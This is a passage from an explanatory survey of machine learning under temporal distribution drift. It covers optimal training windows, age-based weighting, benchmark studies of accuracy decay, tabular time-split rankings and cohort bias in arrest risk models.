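Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, studied a stream in which one example arrives at each time step and the distribution changes slightly between steps. They measure the change from a distribution P to a distribution Q by its discrepancy:

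disc(P, Q) = max over f of |R_P(f) − R_Q(f)|

The discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference in risk between them for any model f in the class. Mansour and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 for moving models between domains, and Ben-David and colleagues studied a related distance in 2010. Earlier work on drift had measured the total difference between two distributions, which can be large even when no model's risk changes. Suppose the inputs are points on a plane, and both the labels and the models depend only on horizontal position. Moving the points up or down changes the distribution, but the discrepancy between the old and new distributions is zero.

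Suppose the discrepancy between consecutive steps is at most Δ, and a developer applies ERM to the last m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model's risk on the next example exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

4ℜ_m + (m + 1)Δ + 2M √(log(2/δ) / 2m)

The first term contains the Rademacher complexity, ℜ_m, which measures how well the class can fit m random labels. It falls roughly as √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. The third term, in which M is the largest possible loss, allows for an unlucky sample. It also shrinks as m grows.

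The middle term accounts for drift. The distribution k steps before the next one differs from it by at most kΔ, so the average difference over the window is at most (m + 1)Δ/2. The bound includes this average twice because drift can make the chosen model look better than it is and the best model look worse.

Dropping the constants and the third term leaves √(d/m) + Δm, which is smallest at

m* = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

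With d = 10 and Δ = 0.001, the best window is about 136 examples.

| Window m | Sampling error √(d/m) | Drift error Δm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 136 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 272 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The figure of 136 depends on the constants and is not a recommendation, but the way the best window scales with drift is informative. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window is only 4.6 times longer, at 630 examples, and the sum falls to 0.19. The window does not need to be exact, since halving it from the optimum raises the sum by 11% and doubling it raises the sum by 14%.

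The window should also be shorter when each period supplies more data. If each period supplies B examples and Δ is the drift per period, the best number of periods is (d / 4BΔ²)^(1/3). With eight times as much data per period, the window should reach back half as far, though it then contains four times as many examples. Valavi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route, and warn that a developer who tunes age weights on a small subset of the data to save time will give recent examples too little weight in the full set.

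At the best window, the sum is proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3). Barve and Long had already proved that no method can improve on this rate for classification in general. A better rate is possible if the class always contains a model that makes no mistakes. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) explain in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* that the sampling error then falls roughly as d/m. In the example, the best window becomes √(d/Δ) = 100 examples and the sum drops to 0.2.

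### Choosing a window without knowing the drift rate

Developers rarely know Δ. Hanneke and colleagues do without it by extending the window as long as some model makes very few mistakes on the data inside, but their guarantee holds only if the model class contains the true rule. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removed this requirement.

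Their algorithm starts with the latest example and repeatedly tests whether to double the window from r examples to 2r. At each step, it finds the model whose average loss differs most between the two windows. If the difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is a bound on the sampling error that shrinks roughly as 1/√r, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and returns r. The algorithm checks whether the extra examples differ from the recent ones by more than chance could explain, without estimating the drift itself.

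For classifiers, the algorithm makes this comparison by flipping the labels of the newer r examples, keeping those of the older r, and training one classifier on all of them. If both halves follow the same rule, every classifier has an error of about 50% on this set. A much lower error means that the rule has changed.

With high probability, the resulting excess risk on the current distribution is within a constant factor of

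min over r of [ √(d/r) + max over t < r of disc(P_now, P_now−t) ]

apart from a small extra term for trying several windows. The algorithm therefore does nearly as well, in terms of this bound, as if the developer had known the drift and chosen the best window. If there is no drift, it keeps at least half of the data, and the error shrinks at the usual rate. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

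The guarantee depends on how far past distributions are from the present one, not on the sum of the steps between them. Suppose the rule moves back and forth by 0.001 at each step, so past rules are never more than 0.001 from the present one. Ignoring constants, a window chosen from the step size alone would contain about 100 examples and give an error of about 0.1. The adaptive algorithm can use the whole history, and its error approaches 0.001.

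In practice, the constant factor could be large. If S(r) were exactly √(d/r) with d = 10, the stopping threshold would stay above ½, the largest difference possible, until r passed 640, so the algorithm could not stop before 1,024 examples, however fast the drift. The theory also assumes independent examples and an exact solution to each training problem, which is infeasible for many model classes.

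Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, use a related method to estimate how large an investment's losses could be. They choose the longest window whose estimate performs nearly as well on every shorter recent window as the best estimate for that window, within a tolerance they set by resampling the data. On market data, the adaptive windows responded to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic sooner than fixed windows, which reacted after long delays.

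### Weighting examples by age

A window gives full weight to every example inside it and none to the rest. A smoother alternative is to reduce each example's weight with age, unlike importance weighting, which depends on the input rather than the date. Jeong and colleagues derive age-based weights with a method called RIDER ("risk minimization under dynamically evolving regimes").

The model starts from a fixed parent distribution. In each period, a random factor W with mean 1 multiplies the probability of each small region of inputs and answers. The factors are independent between regions but correlated over time. They are meant to represent the many small, unpredictable changes that remain after a developer has accounted for trends and seasons.

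Let βₖ be the weight on the data from k periods ago. With the weights summing to 1, the expected excess risk is proportional to

E[(W_next − Σₖ βₖ W₍ₖ₎)²] + Σₖ βₖ² rₖ

where W₍ₖ₎ is the factor from k periods ago and rₖ is inversely proportional to that period's number of examples. The first term measures how badly the weighted past predicts the next period's factors, and the second is sampling noise. Choosing the weights therefore becomes a forecasting problem, and three common practices appear as special cases.

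If examples are so scarce that sampling noise dominates, the best weights are proportional to each period's number of examples, as in ordinary pooled ERM.

If examples are plentiful and a fraction φ of each period's deviation from the parent distribution carries over to the next, the best weighting gives the latest period φ and spreads the remaining 1 − φ evenly over all K periods, including the latest. The older periods still get some weight because deviations fade, so the long-run average helps to predict the next period. With φ = 0.8 and K = 10, the latest period gets 0.82 and each of the others gets 0.02. Training on recent data alone is therefore optimal only when φ is close to 1.

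Exponential decay is best when part of each deviation lasts for only one period. The latest period is then a noisy guide, and averaging it with its neighbours helps. The weights are

βₖ = (1/K)(1 − φ)/(1 − θ) + (φ − θ) θ^(k−1)

where θ, which is smaller than φ, sets the rate of decay. With φ = 0.9 and θ = 0.5, the decaying part is 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, and an even share of 0.2 is spread over all periods.

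RIDER can mix the three patterns and tune their proportions by cross-validation. It can also choose the weights that best reproduce each period's summary statistics from those of earlier periods.

Jeong and colleagues first tested the method on the school portraits, using networks that Yao and colleagues had trained on pictures from before 1970. They fitted new final layers with RIDER's weights. Accuracy on later portraits improved for ten of the eleven training methods, by 0.2 to 5.6 percentage points, and fell by 0.2 points for group DRO. For ERM, it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. Each figure averages only three networks, and the ERM networks varied widely before the change. The comparison is also with the original networks, so fitting new final layers may account for part of the gain, regardless of the weights.

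The second test was to predict the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012, with a linear model refitted every week. RIDER had a lower error than pooling and than training on the last ten weeks (p < 0.001 for both). Its error did not differ detectably from that of the simpler exponential weights that financial analysts already use (p = 0.57), and its own weights resembled them on average.

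The third test predicted the length of New York taxi rides in late December 2022 from rides in the three previous Decembers. To set the weights, the researchers compared each year's November with November 2022. Across 100 random samples of rides, RIDER beat both pooling and using 2021 alone (p < 0.00001). Probably because of the pandemic, it usually gave 2020 no weight and 2019 slightly more than 2021, which no rule based on age alone would have done.

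### How fast data lose value

The best window depends on the drift rate, which varies widely between subjects. In the previous section's Reddit experiment, text took about seven years to lose half its value for predicting the next word. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurement for separate forums, again using 100 MB of old text, and fitted an exponential curve to each forum's decline in value.

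| Reddit forum | Half-life of the data (years) |
|---|---|
| History | 169 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Movies | 27 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| American football (NFL) | 6.9 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 3.7 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

Reddit dates only from 2005, so the figure for history means only that the text showed almost no decline. The researchers attribute the gap between basketball and American football to the number of games each team plays in a season, 82 against 16. Baseball teams play 162, yet baseball's half-life is 5.7 years, which the researchers attribute to longer playing careers. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

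A half-life describes how quickly an old dataset loses value when used on its own, so it does not set a cut-off date for training data. Text that has lost half its value may still improve a model when recent text is scarce. The half-lives also apply to datasets of 100 MB, and larger ones should lose value faster.

### When age is a poor guide

The smooth curve for politics obscures an abrupt change. Text from October 2012 lost most of its value in 2015, as the American presidential campaign began, so a window based on the average rate would have been too short before the change and too long after it. After a break, the window should ideally reach back only a little beyond it, but at first there are few new examples. In the earlier example of estimating an average, recent points alone beat a very large old sample once there are more than s²/d² of them. That threshold is 4 points if the mean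 has moved by half a standard deviation and 64 if it has moved by an eighth.

*When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out that standard drift detectors signal a change without indicating how much new data retraining needs. In an anomaly detection experiment, *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) found that a model with a window of 2,000 examples adapted more slowly after a change than one with a window of 100, but eventually performed better. The paper therefore proposes a system that combines models with windows of different lengths.

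Seasons cause a different problem, because data from a year ago can be more relevant than data from last month. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, studied how developers should combine validation scores from successive past periods when choosing a model. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, in 1983, from sex to education. Model selection was slow to reflect this change when all periods were weighted equally. Using only the latest period worked best with large samples and worst with small ones.

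In sixteen years of flight-delay data, by contrast, the best predictor changed with the seasons, so the latest period was misleading. Equal weights did best once there were at least 250 flights per month. Weights with a decay rate fixed in advance were never the worst choice in either dataset, so they are a reasonable default for a developer who doesn't know whether a change will last.

Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee covers only unbroken windows that end in the present, so it does not solve the seasonal problem either. A developer who wants last December's data without last summer's has to select by season, as in the taxi test. A one-off disruption can also be a reason to skip recent data. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (*Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts*, 2024) note that if the latest period was a pandemic and conditions have since returned to normal, an older period may resemble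 the present more closely.

Weighting training data toward the present can easily lose rare events altogether. With a half-life of nine weeks, one of the settings in the stock test, a week of trading during a crash two years ago counts about 1/3,000 as much as the latest week. A model could then predict ordinary days well and still have almost no information about the next crash. Li and colleagues describe banking rules that address this by requiring forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, to use a 12-month period of market stress as well as at least 250 observations. Replay in language models likewise deliberately keeps some older data in training.

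A single window or set of weights treats every feature as if it aged at the same rate. RIDER has this assumption built in, because its random factors affect every part of the data equally. Suppose a model needs two groups of features, each with d = 10, and one drifts at 0.001 per step and the other at 0.0001. Their best windows are 136 and 630 examples, respectively. Using 136 for both raises the slower group's sum of errors by about 50%, while using 630 for both raises the faster group's by about 85%.

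A neural network can partly avoid this compromise if its earlier layers learn from the whole archive and only its last layer is retrained on a short window of recent data.

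## How much accuracy do models lose on later years, and which features age fastest?

On benchmarks of time-stamped data, models lose from almost nothing to nearly 20 percentage points of accuracy when tested on later periods, and the loss depends heavily on the task. In text, names and events age faster than topics. In images, there is less evidence that the most discriminating features age first.

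### Decay on the school portraits

Holzinger and Colletti divided the school portraits into yearly slices and trained 21 kinds of image model on everything up to each year in turn. As in the drift matrix described earlier, let Mᵢⱼ be the accuracy in year j of a model trained up to year i. They define decay as

decay = (mean of all Mᵢᵢ) − (mean of all Mᵢⱼ with j > i)

The first mean is accuracy on held-out portraits from the cutoff year itself, and the second is accuracy on all later years.

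Twelve of the models learned from the portraits alone. They included convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, and multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The other nine were frozen encoders, pretrained on other images and given only a new last layer. The table shows a selection of the models. Its last column gives the points each model lost as a share of its starting accuracy above 50%, the score expected from guessing.

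| Model | Cutoff year | Later years | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large residual network (a deeper convolutional type) | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| Large perceptron | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% |
| Small perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
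| CLIP, frozen | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The nine frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that best separate the classes within a period are the first to lose their meaning. They think frozen encoders rely on coarser features, which are less accurate at first but decay more gradually.

### Do sharper features age faster?

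Models that start with higher accuracy lose more points, with a correlation of 0.96 across the 21 models. Some of this correlation is built in, because the decay formula includes starting accuracy. A model that starts at 66% can lose only 16 points before it is guessing, while one that starts at 93% can lose 43. The convolutional networks lose about a third of their above-chance accuracy, which is near the bottom of the range. This suggests that sharper features don't age faster, since the networks would then be expected to lose a larger share than the other models. They also remain the most accurate models on later years.

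The averaging adds a second problem. Each cutoff year contributes one value to the cutoff-year mean, but early cutoffs contribute more values to the later-year mean than late ones do. With 104 yearly slices, about three-quarters of the later-year values come from models with cutoffs in the first half of the timeline, which had the least training data. If the portraits never changed and accuracy rose evenly from 60% to 90% as the training set grew, the cutoff-year mean would be 75% and the later-year mean 70%, an apparent decay of 5 points. The effect is larger for models that improve more with data, as the convolutional networks do.

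Comparing models at a single cutoff avoids this problem and changes the ordering. For models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average, the convolutional networks 16.7 and the perceptrons 12.4. At the 1978 cutoff, every family scored higher on later years than on 1978 itself, by 1.4 to 5.9 points. Each cutoff-year score covers only one year's portraits, so an unusually hard year can make later years look easy. Yao and colleagues also found that models trained on pre-1970 portraits did better on the early 1990s than on the early 1980s.

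Holzinger and Colletti also used saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the large convolutional network's sensitivity moved from a diffuse area around the cheeks and mouth to two compact spots at the eyes, while the perceptron's stayed spread over the whole frame. They take this as a sign that precise features tie a network to its period.

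The maps show where a network is sensitive, but not whether the feature there has aged. The drift that Holzinger and Colletti name is in hairstyles, clothing and image quality, none of which is especially concentrated at the eyes. The large perceptron shown in the maps lost 12.2 points, and the small residual network, which had a more focused map, lost 12.3. A more direct test would be to cover the eyes in old and new portraits and compare the drops in accuracy.

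Model size complicates the comparison further. The steadiest perceptron has 98,000 parameters. The two larger ones, with 410,000 and 2.1 million, each lost more than 12 points. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that size and architecture are partly confounded and that they did not isolate the cues responsible.

### Product reviews and scientific papers

Holzinger and Colletti trained small networks on frozen embeddings from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that converts each word into a list of numbers. One task was to predict an Amazon review's star rating from its text, using 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. They measured squared error separately for each star rating and averaged the results, so lower scores are better.

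Recurrent networks, which process words in order, were among the most accurate in the cutoff period, but their error grew the most. One network's error rose from 0.70 to 0.82, an increase of 18%. Feed-forward networks, which average the word embeddings and ignore order, started with an error of about 0.76, which rose by 10% to 12%. Models with frozen encoders and a single new layer started with an even higher error, but it rose by only 5% to 10%.

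This is better evidence for their reading than the portraits are. The more accurate models lost more even in proportion to their starting error, and the recurrent family had the largest increase in error at three of the four cutoffs with reported family averages. However, the recurrent networks were still more accurate than the feed-forward networks on later reviews at the 2017, 2020 and 2023 cutoffs. They fell behind only at the earliest cutoff, when they had half a year of reviews to learn from.

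The third task was to assign papers from the preprint server arXiv to seven subject categories, using titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025. The families trained on the embeddings started with an AUC of 97% to 98% and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. Most frozen encoders lost similar amounts, but DeBERTa and ELECTRA, which had the lowest starting scores, lost 6.5 and 7.3 points. DeBERTa had been the steadiest model on the Amazon reviews, which suggests that robustness over time depends on the task as much as on the encoder.

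Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small losses to the embeddings, which already capture a paper's topic, so no architecture finds useful features that the others miss. RoBERTa's training text runs to February 2019, so even a classifier with a 2000 cutoff uses embeddings shaped by nearly two decades of later writing. The test therefore understates how much accuracy a system actually built in 2000 would have lost.

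The loss in accuracy also depends on the choice of categories. Yao and colleagues used the same archive but trained models to sort papers into 172 categories from their titles alone. Accuracy fell by about 8 points on later papers. They note, for example, that the phrase "neural network attack" was once typical of computer security papers but later became more common in machine learning.

### Names and events age faster than topics

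*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compares two ways of training models on five Twitter tasks. One training set contains only tweets from before the test period, while the other is the same size but also includes tweets from the test period. Both models are tested on the same tweets, so a harder test period cannot explain a difference between them.

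| Task | Average loss from training on earlier tweets only |
|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4.5 points |
| Finding names and classifying them | 2.4 |
| Deciding what a name refers to | 1.7 |
| Classifying topics | 0.8 |
| Classifying sentiment | −0.1 |

Two of the three tasks with clear losses are about names. The third, detecting hate speech, depends on names indirectly, because its dataset came from searches for tweets about particular events. Ushio and Camacho-Collados also found that common mistakes involved tweets that can't be understood without knowing the person or thing named. Words that express pleasure or anger, by contrast, have kept their meaning.

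The length of the gap between training and test data does not explain this pattern. The hate speech test set began the day after its training data ended, while the sentiment test set began a year after its training data ended. Part of the hate speech loss came from a change in the proportion of hateful tweets. When the researchers equalised that proportion in the two training sets, the loss shrank but did not disappear.

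They also compared language models whose pretraining text covered the test period with models whose text did not, and found no consistent difference in how much performance fell. Earlier exposure to the vocabulary therefore probably does not fully explain the small losses on scientific papers. Broad topics may be easier to recognise from words that stay in use.

### Do methods built for robustness beat ERM?

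Yao and colleagues built *Wild-Time* in 2022 to test whether any existing method handled changes over time better than ERM. They compared ERM with 12 alternatives on six tasks, training on earlier years and testing on later ones. The last column of the table gives the best later-period score among the alternatives.

| Task | ERM, training period | ERM, later period | Best alternative, later period |
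|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from school portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 84.3% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Subject of research papers | 53.8% | 45.9% | 50.4% |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the figures in the table work out to a drop of 11.5 points, or about 15% in relative terms. ERM did much better on the later examples when it was trained on examples from both periods, so the drop was not simply due to the later examples being harder.

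On most of the six tasks, at least one of the 12 alternatives did better than ERM, but none did so on more than three. Picking the best of the 12 after seeing the test results also exaggerates its advantage. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the portraits, for instance, ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.2 points over three runs, more than its gap to the best alternative.

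Several of the alternatives are designed to learn features that work equally well in every period. Yao and colleagues adapted them to timestamped data by treating overlapping windows of time as separate groups. Group DRO minimises the loss in the window where it is highest, and CORAL makes the representations of different windows statistically similar. These methods can remove only differences that exist between training periods, so they can't correct for a feature that fails only after those periods.

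Methods that update a model one period at a time did better than ERM on research papers and readmissions. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the extra influence of the last few training periods, a benefit that a shorter window or age-based weights can also provide. On the satellite images, these methods scored about 10 points lower than ERM.

### Predictions about hospital patients

The two hospital tasks show how unstable the rankings can be. Both used diagnosis and treatment codes from the same records, with admissions from 2008 to 2013 for training and later ones for testing. All five methods designed to learn stable features scored higher than ERM at predicting deaths in hospital, but lower at predicting readmissions. ERM's score for deaths had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs, so its disadvantage there may be due to chance.

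*Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) pretrained a model on one hospital's records and tested it at a second hospital system, including on patients from the COVID-19 pandemic. Performance fell much less for predictions of death than for other predictions, and fine-tuning substantially improved performance on the pandemic data. But those data differed from the pretraining data in both hospital and period, so the improvement does not show how well fine-tuning corrects for time alone.

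### Extrapolating from past changes

A method can try to predict how the model should change, instead of looking for features that stay the same. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested simple ways to do this. They updated a network on each new period and saved its weights every time. They tried averaging the saved weights, shrinking the latest ones towards zero, and extending the most recent change in a straight line.

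None of these methods consistently beat the latest network left unchanged. Shrinking the weights helped on two news tasks but did poorly on the *Wild-Time* datasets. Extending the recent change in the weights did worse than using the latest weights. To find out why, Madaan and colleagues used future news articles to choose the best step length. The best step was often shorter than the last change in the weights, and sometimes negative, meaning the weights should have moved in the opposite direction.

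They also repeated the comparison between ERM and the older robust methods on four of the *Wild-Time* datasets, and again found no consistent winner. They explain that without an assumption about how the data change, the future can differ from the past in any way. A method can work in general only if that assumption is roughly right.

The strongest counterexample is *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026), which introduces LoTiC, a method for modelling change over time in pretrained networks. LoTiC came first in nine of ten settings on real data. On the school portraits, it made 20.5% to 37.8% fewer errors than the best competing method. ERM, one of the competitors, had an error rate of 12.5% to 13.8%, depending on the size of the pretrained network.

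These gains are large enough that the 2022 conclusion no longer holds in its strongest form. Madaan and colleagues tested only simple extrapolations because they considered more complex ones impractical for large networks. LoTiC's results suggest that a better model of the change can help, but the change must still continue predictably. ERM on well-chosen recent data remains a sensible baseline, and a time-aware method should have to beat it on several successive test periods.

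### Do rankings change when the split follows time?

Much of the data companies use comes in tables of dated records, such as loans, orders and insurance quotes. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks of tabular data. After removing those with quality problems, they found 53 that might contain changes over time, but only 15 of these had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split. They assembled eight new datasets with timestamps and up to about a thousand features.

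To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues trained four types of model on three time-ordered and three random splits of each dataset, keeping the sizes the same. The ranking of the models changed on some datasets. XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets when the split followed time. They suggest that trees may use time-related clues that help only when the training and test records come from the same dates. XGBoost still had one of the best average ranks under time-ordered testing, so it mostly lost margin rather than rank.

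Models that predict from similar past records did worse on TabReD than their results on earlier benchmarks had suggested. Cai and Ye traced part of this to TabReD's choice of validation data, which is used to tune a model and decide when to stop training. TabReD reserved the newest records before the test period for validation, so the models never trained on them.

Cai and Ye kept the validation and test records fixed and moved the training period closer to the test date. Performance improved by 1.6% on average across three models, and by 2.2% for ModernNCA, which predicts from similar records. They then proposed training on the newest records and validating on the oldest. Across eleven models, this performed 2.2% better on average than TabReD's approach. Choosing the validation records at random gave the same average gain, but the results varied much more from run to run.

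The choice of validation data also affected the ranking, even though the test records were the same. With random validation, TabM, a neural network, had the best average rank. With validation on the oldest records, CatBoost, another tree-based model, came first and TabM fell to third. A ranking from a time-ordered benchmark therefore depends on which models train on the newest data, as well as on how well each model handles change.

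In other datasets, every model scores lower with a time-ordered split than with a random one, and by a similar amount. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, for example, the random split raised AUC in one test period by about 0.014 for all three models. The pattern is similar for predicting delays in *Aeolus* (2025), a collection of flight records. A perceptron's AUC fell from 0.645 with a random split to 0.600 with a time-ordered one, while a more elaborate network fell from 0.671 to 0.623 and still scored higher.

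Model rankings changed more in a hospital example. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) compared six models that predict when a child can switch from intravenous to oral treatment. LightGBM, a tree-based model, ranked fifth by AUC with a random split of patients and second when the test patients were the most recent 20%. Logistic regression ranked first in both tests. LightGBM's AUC fell from 0.797 to 0.756, while three neural networks that process sequences fell from about 0.84 to about 0.75. LightGBM's exact rank in the time-ordered test means little because it led the best of those networks by only 0.003, well within the variation between runs.

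The largest recent comparison, *Beyond IID* (2026), covers 142 datasets and includes tabular foundation models. These networks are pretrained on many tables, then take a new training table as part of their input and predict without changing their weights. After controlling for dataset size and other properties, *Beyond IID* found that time order had no significant effect on the best foundation model's rank. Before these controls, the foundation models appeared to do worse on time-ordered datasets than on others. But 57% of the time-ordered datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest, and the foundation models did badly on large datasets generally.

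That analysis compares different datasets, so it cannot show the effect of splitting the same records differently, as TabReD's experiment can. It does show how easily poor performance on large tables can be mistaken for poor performance under change over time. *Beyond IID* also compared random and time-aware validation within the training period, for datasets split by time or by group, and the overall model ranking stayed the same. One likely reason this result differs from Cai and Ye's is that *Beyond IID* rotates validation through the whole training period, so most of the fitted models still learn from the newest records.

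## Do longer institutional records improve predictions about people?

Longer records improve predictions at some institutions but make no difference or do harm at others. In a study of 23 colleges, the effect of adding students from earlier years to the training data varied from college to college. In a study of arrests in Chicago, models fitted to people born mostly in the 1980s greatly overestimated the risk of arrest for people born in the mid-1990s. An institution's own decisions can also determine which outcomes it records, so new data may repeat the old pattern, a problem that most benchmarks leave out.

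### A simulation with known shifts

*When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from *Wild-Time*, starts with simulated records. The researchers generated 5,000 cases for each of 50 periods, with 15 continuous and four yes-or-no features per case. They drew every outcome from a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and then fitted logistic regressions to predict outcomes in a fixed final period. They trained first on the most recent data, then added progressively older data.

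When nothing changed over time, AUC rose slightly as the window grew, then levelled off. It stayed flat when only the inputs drifted. When the true coefficients moved gradually from one set of values to another, AUC held steady for short windows and fell as they got longer. It fell by less when both the inputs and the coefficients drifted.

The flat result under covariate shift follows from the design. Logistic regression is well-specified here, so older inputs do not bias the fit. A single period of 5,000 cases also gives fairly precise estimates of the 19 coefficients, so older data can improve them only a little. The result is therefore weak evidence about real records, where nobody knows whether the model class contains the true relation.

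Under concept shift, AUC declines only after a delay because small errors in the model's coefficients barely change how it ranks people, and AUC measures only that ranking. The true coefficients move 1/49 of the whole distance in each period, so their average over the last m training periods lags behind the final period by (m + 1)/98 of that distance. A pooled logistic regression settles near this average. The lag is 11% for ten periods and 51% for all 49.

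### Student retention at 23 colleges

The field study used records of 1,307,789 first-year students at 23 community colleges in a southern American state to predict whether a student who entered in the autumn would enrol at the same college a year later. For each college, the test set was the class of 2021, and the training window started as early as 2010 and ended in 2020.

Adding older data improved AUC steadily but modestly at some colleges and made little difference at others. At a third group, AUC rose and then fell as the window lengthened, as expected when older data first reduce sampling error and then add bias. But with only one test year, a fall could also reflect something peculiar to the class of 2021.

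Yao, Tang and colleagues then used regression to relate AUC to the measured size of each shift. Concept shift had no significant main effect across all training sets. When they divided the training sets into three groups by size, concept shift had a clear negative effect in the group with the largest sets (p = 0.003). They suggest that sampling noise hides the effect in small training sets, which agrees with the theory of harmful old data.

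This evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-value. The researchers split the data by training-set size after finding no overall effect. The training windows at each college overlap and share a test set, so they are not independent observations. A training set can also be large because the college is large rather than because the window is long.

Covariate shift had small and inconsistent effects. In the larger training sets, the interaction between the two shifts was positive. In a regression that predicts AUC, this normally means that the two shifts together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects, which fits the simulation, where AUC fell less when both were present. The researchers instead interpret the interaction as compounded harm.

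Concept shift is difficult to measure in real records because the true coefficients are unknown. The researchers estimated each student's probability of re-enrolment from the outcomes of the most similar students, then compared the estimates from the training and test sets. But if the mix of students changes, the most similar students change too, and the measure can show a concept shift where there is none. To correct for this, the researchers removed whatever part of the score a random forest could predict from the covariate shift. Since both shifts tended to grow as the window lengthened, the correction may also have removed some genuine concept shift, which could help explain the missing main effect.

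### Gaps between groups

Older data can improve predictions for one group of people while worsening them for another. In a second simulation, the relation between features and outcomes changed for one of two groups. As the training window grew, AUC fell for that group and rose slightly for the other, because the older data pulled the shared model towards the relation that held for the stable group. When one group's features changed but their relation to outcomes did not, the AUC gap between the groups stayed flat as the window grew.

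Yao, Tang and colleagues found a similar association in the college records when they compared four groups defined by gender and underrepresented racial or ethnic minority status. The gap in AUC between groups was wider when they differed more in concept shift (p = 0.002), but it had no detectable association with differences in covariate shift (p = 0.92). Predictions were not consistently worse for any one group across colleges. A college therefore has to check each group's accuracy at several window lengths, since a window that improves average accuracy may still reduce it for one group.

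### Arrest predictions for a later generation

A model can also rank people well but be wrong about everyone's level of risk. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of error in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, using data on 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago children. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger in the mid-1990s.

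The researchers trained models on the older cohort to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. One set of models used established risk factors such as sex, self-control and family poverty. Another used 35 features, including neighbourhood measures. Both sets predicted the older cohort's arrest rates accurately but greatly overestimated the younger cohort's.

| Model | AUC, older cohort | AUC, younger cohort | Overprediction for younger cohort |
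|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, established risk factors | 0.726 | 0.669 | 89% |
| Penalised logistic regression, 35 features | 0.730 | 0.712 | 56% |

The second model's AUC fell by just 0.018, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed most of the problem. When the first model predicted a 50% risk, the actual arrest rate was about 27%.

Random forests gave similar results. The models overpredicted arrests in all three racial and ethnic groups studied, and among people with very low self-control. Adding arrests at 17 or 18 as a feature reduced the overprediction of later arrests to about 67% and 35% for the two models.

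A lower general arrest rate explains part of the error. In logistic regressions fitted to each cohort, the intercept fell from −0.77 in the older cohort to −1.70 in the younger, which on its own would cut everyone's odds of arrest by 60% without changing how they rank by risk. Some other coefficients also changed, so lowering every prediction by the same factor would not fully correct the model. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort but a higher risk in the younger, and having a single caregiver became a stronger predictor.

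Self-control still helped to distinguish people of the same generation, and the coefficient for low self-control hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.33, but the same score implied a different probability of arrest between generations. Robert Sampson, one of the researchers, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026) that children with high self-control in the older cohorts had the same arrest rate at 20 as children with low self-control in the youngest.

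Montana and colleagues also found that models trained on different cohorts differed in whom they ranked as most at risk. On average, only 53% of the people in one model's top quarter were also in the other's. The overlap was much higher, at 65% to 98%, between different kinds of model trained on the older cohort. But those models were trained on the same people, so the comparison does not show how much rankings would differ merely from training on two small samples. The evidence of changed rankings is weaker than the evidence of overprediction.

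### What the arrest study implies for risk scores

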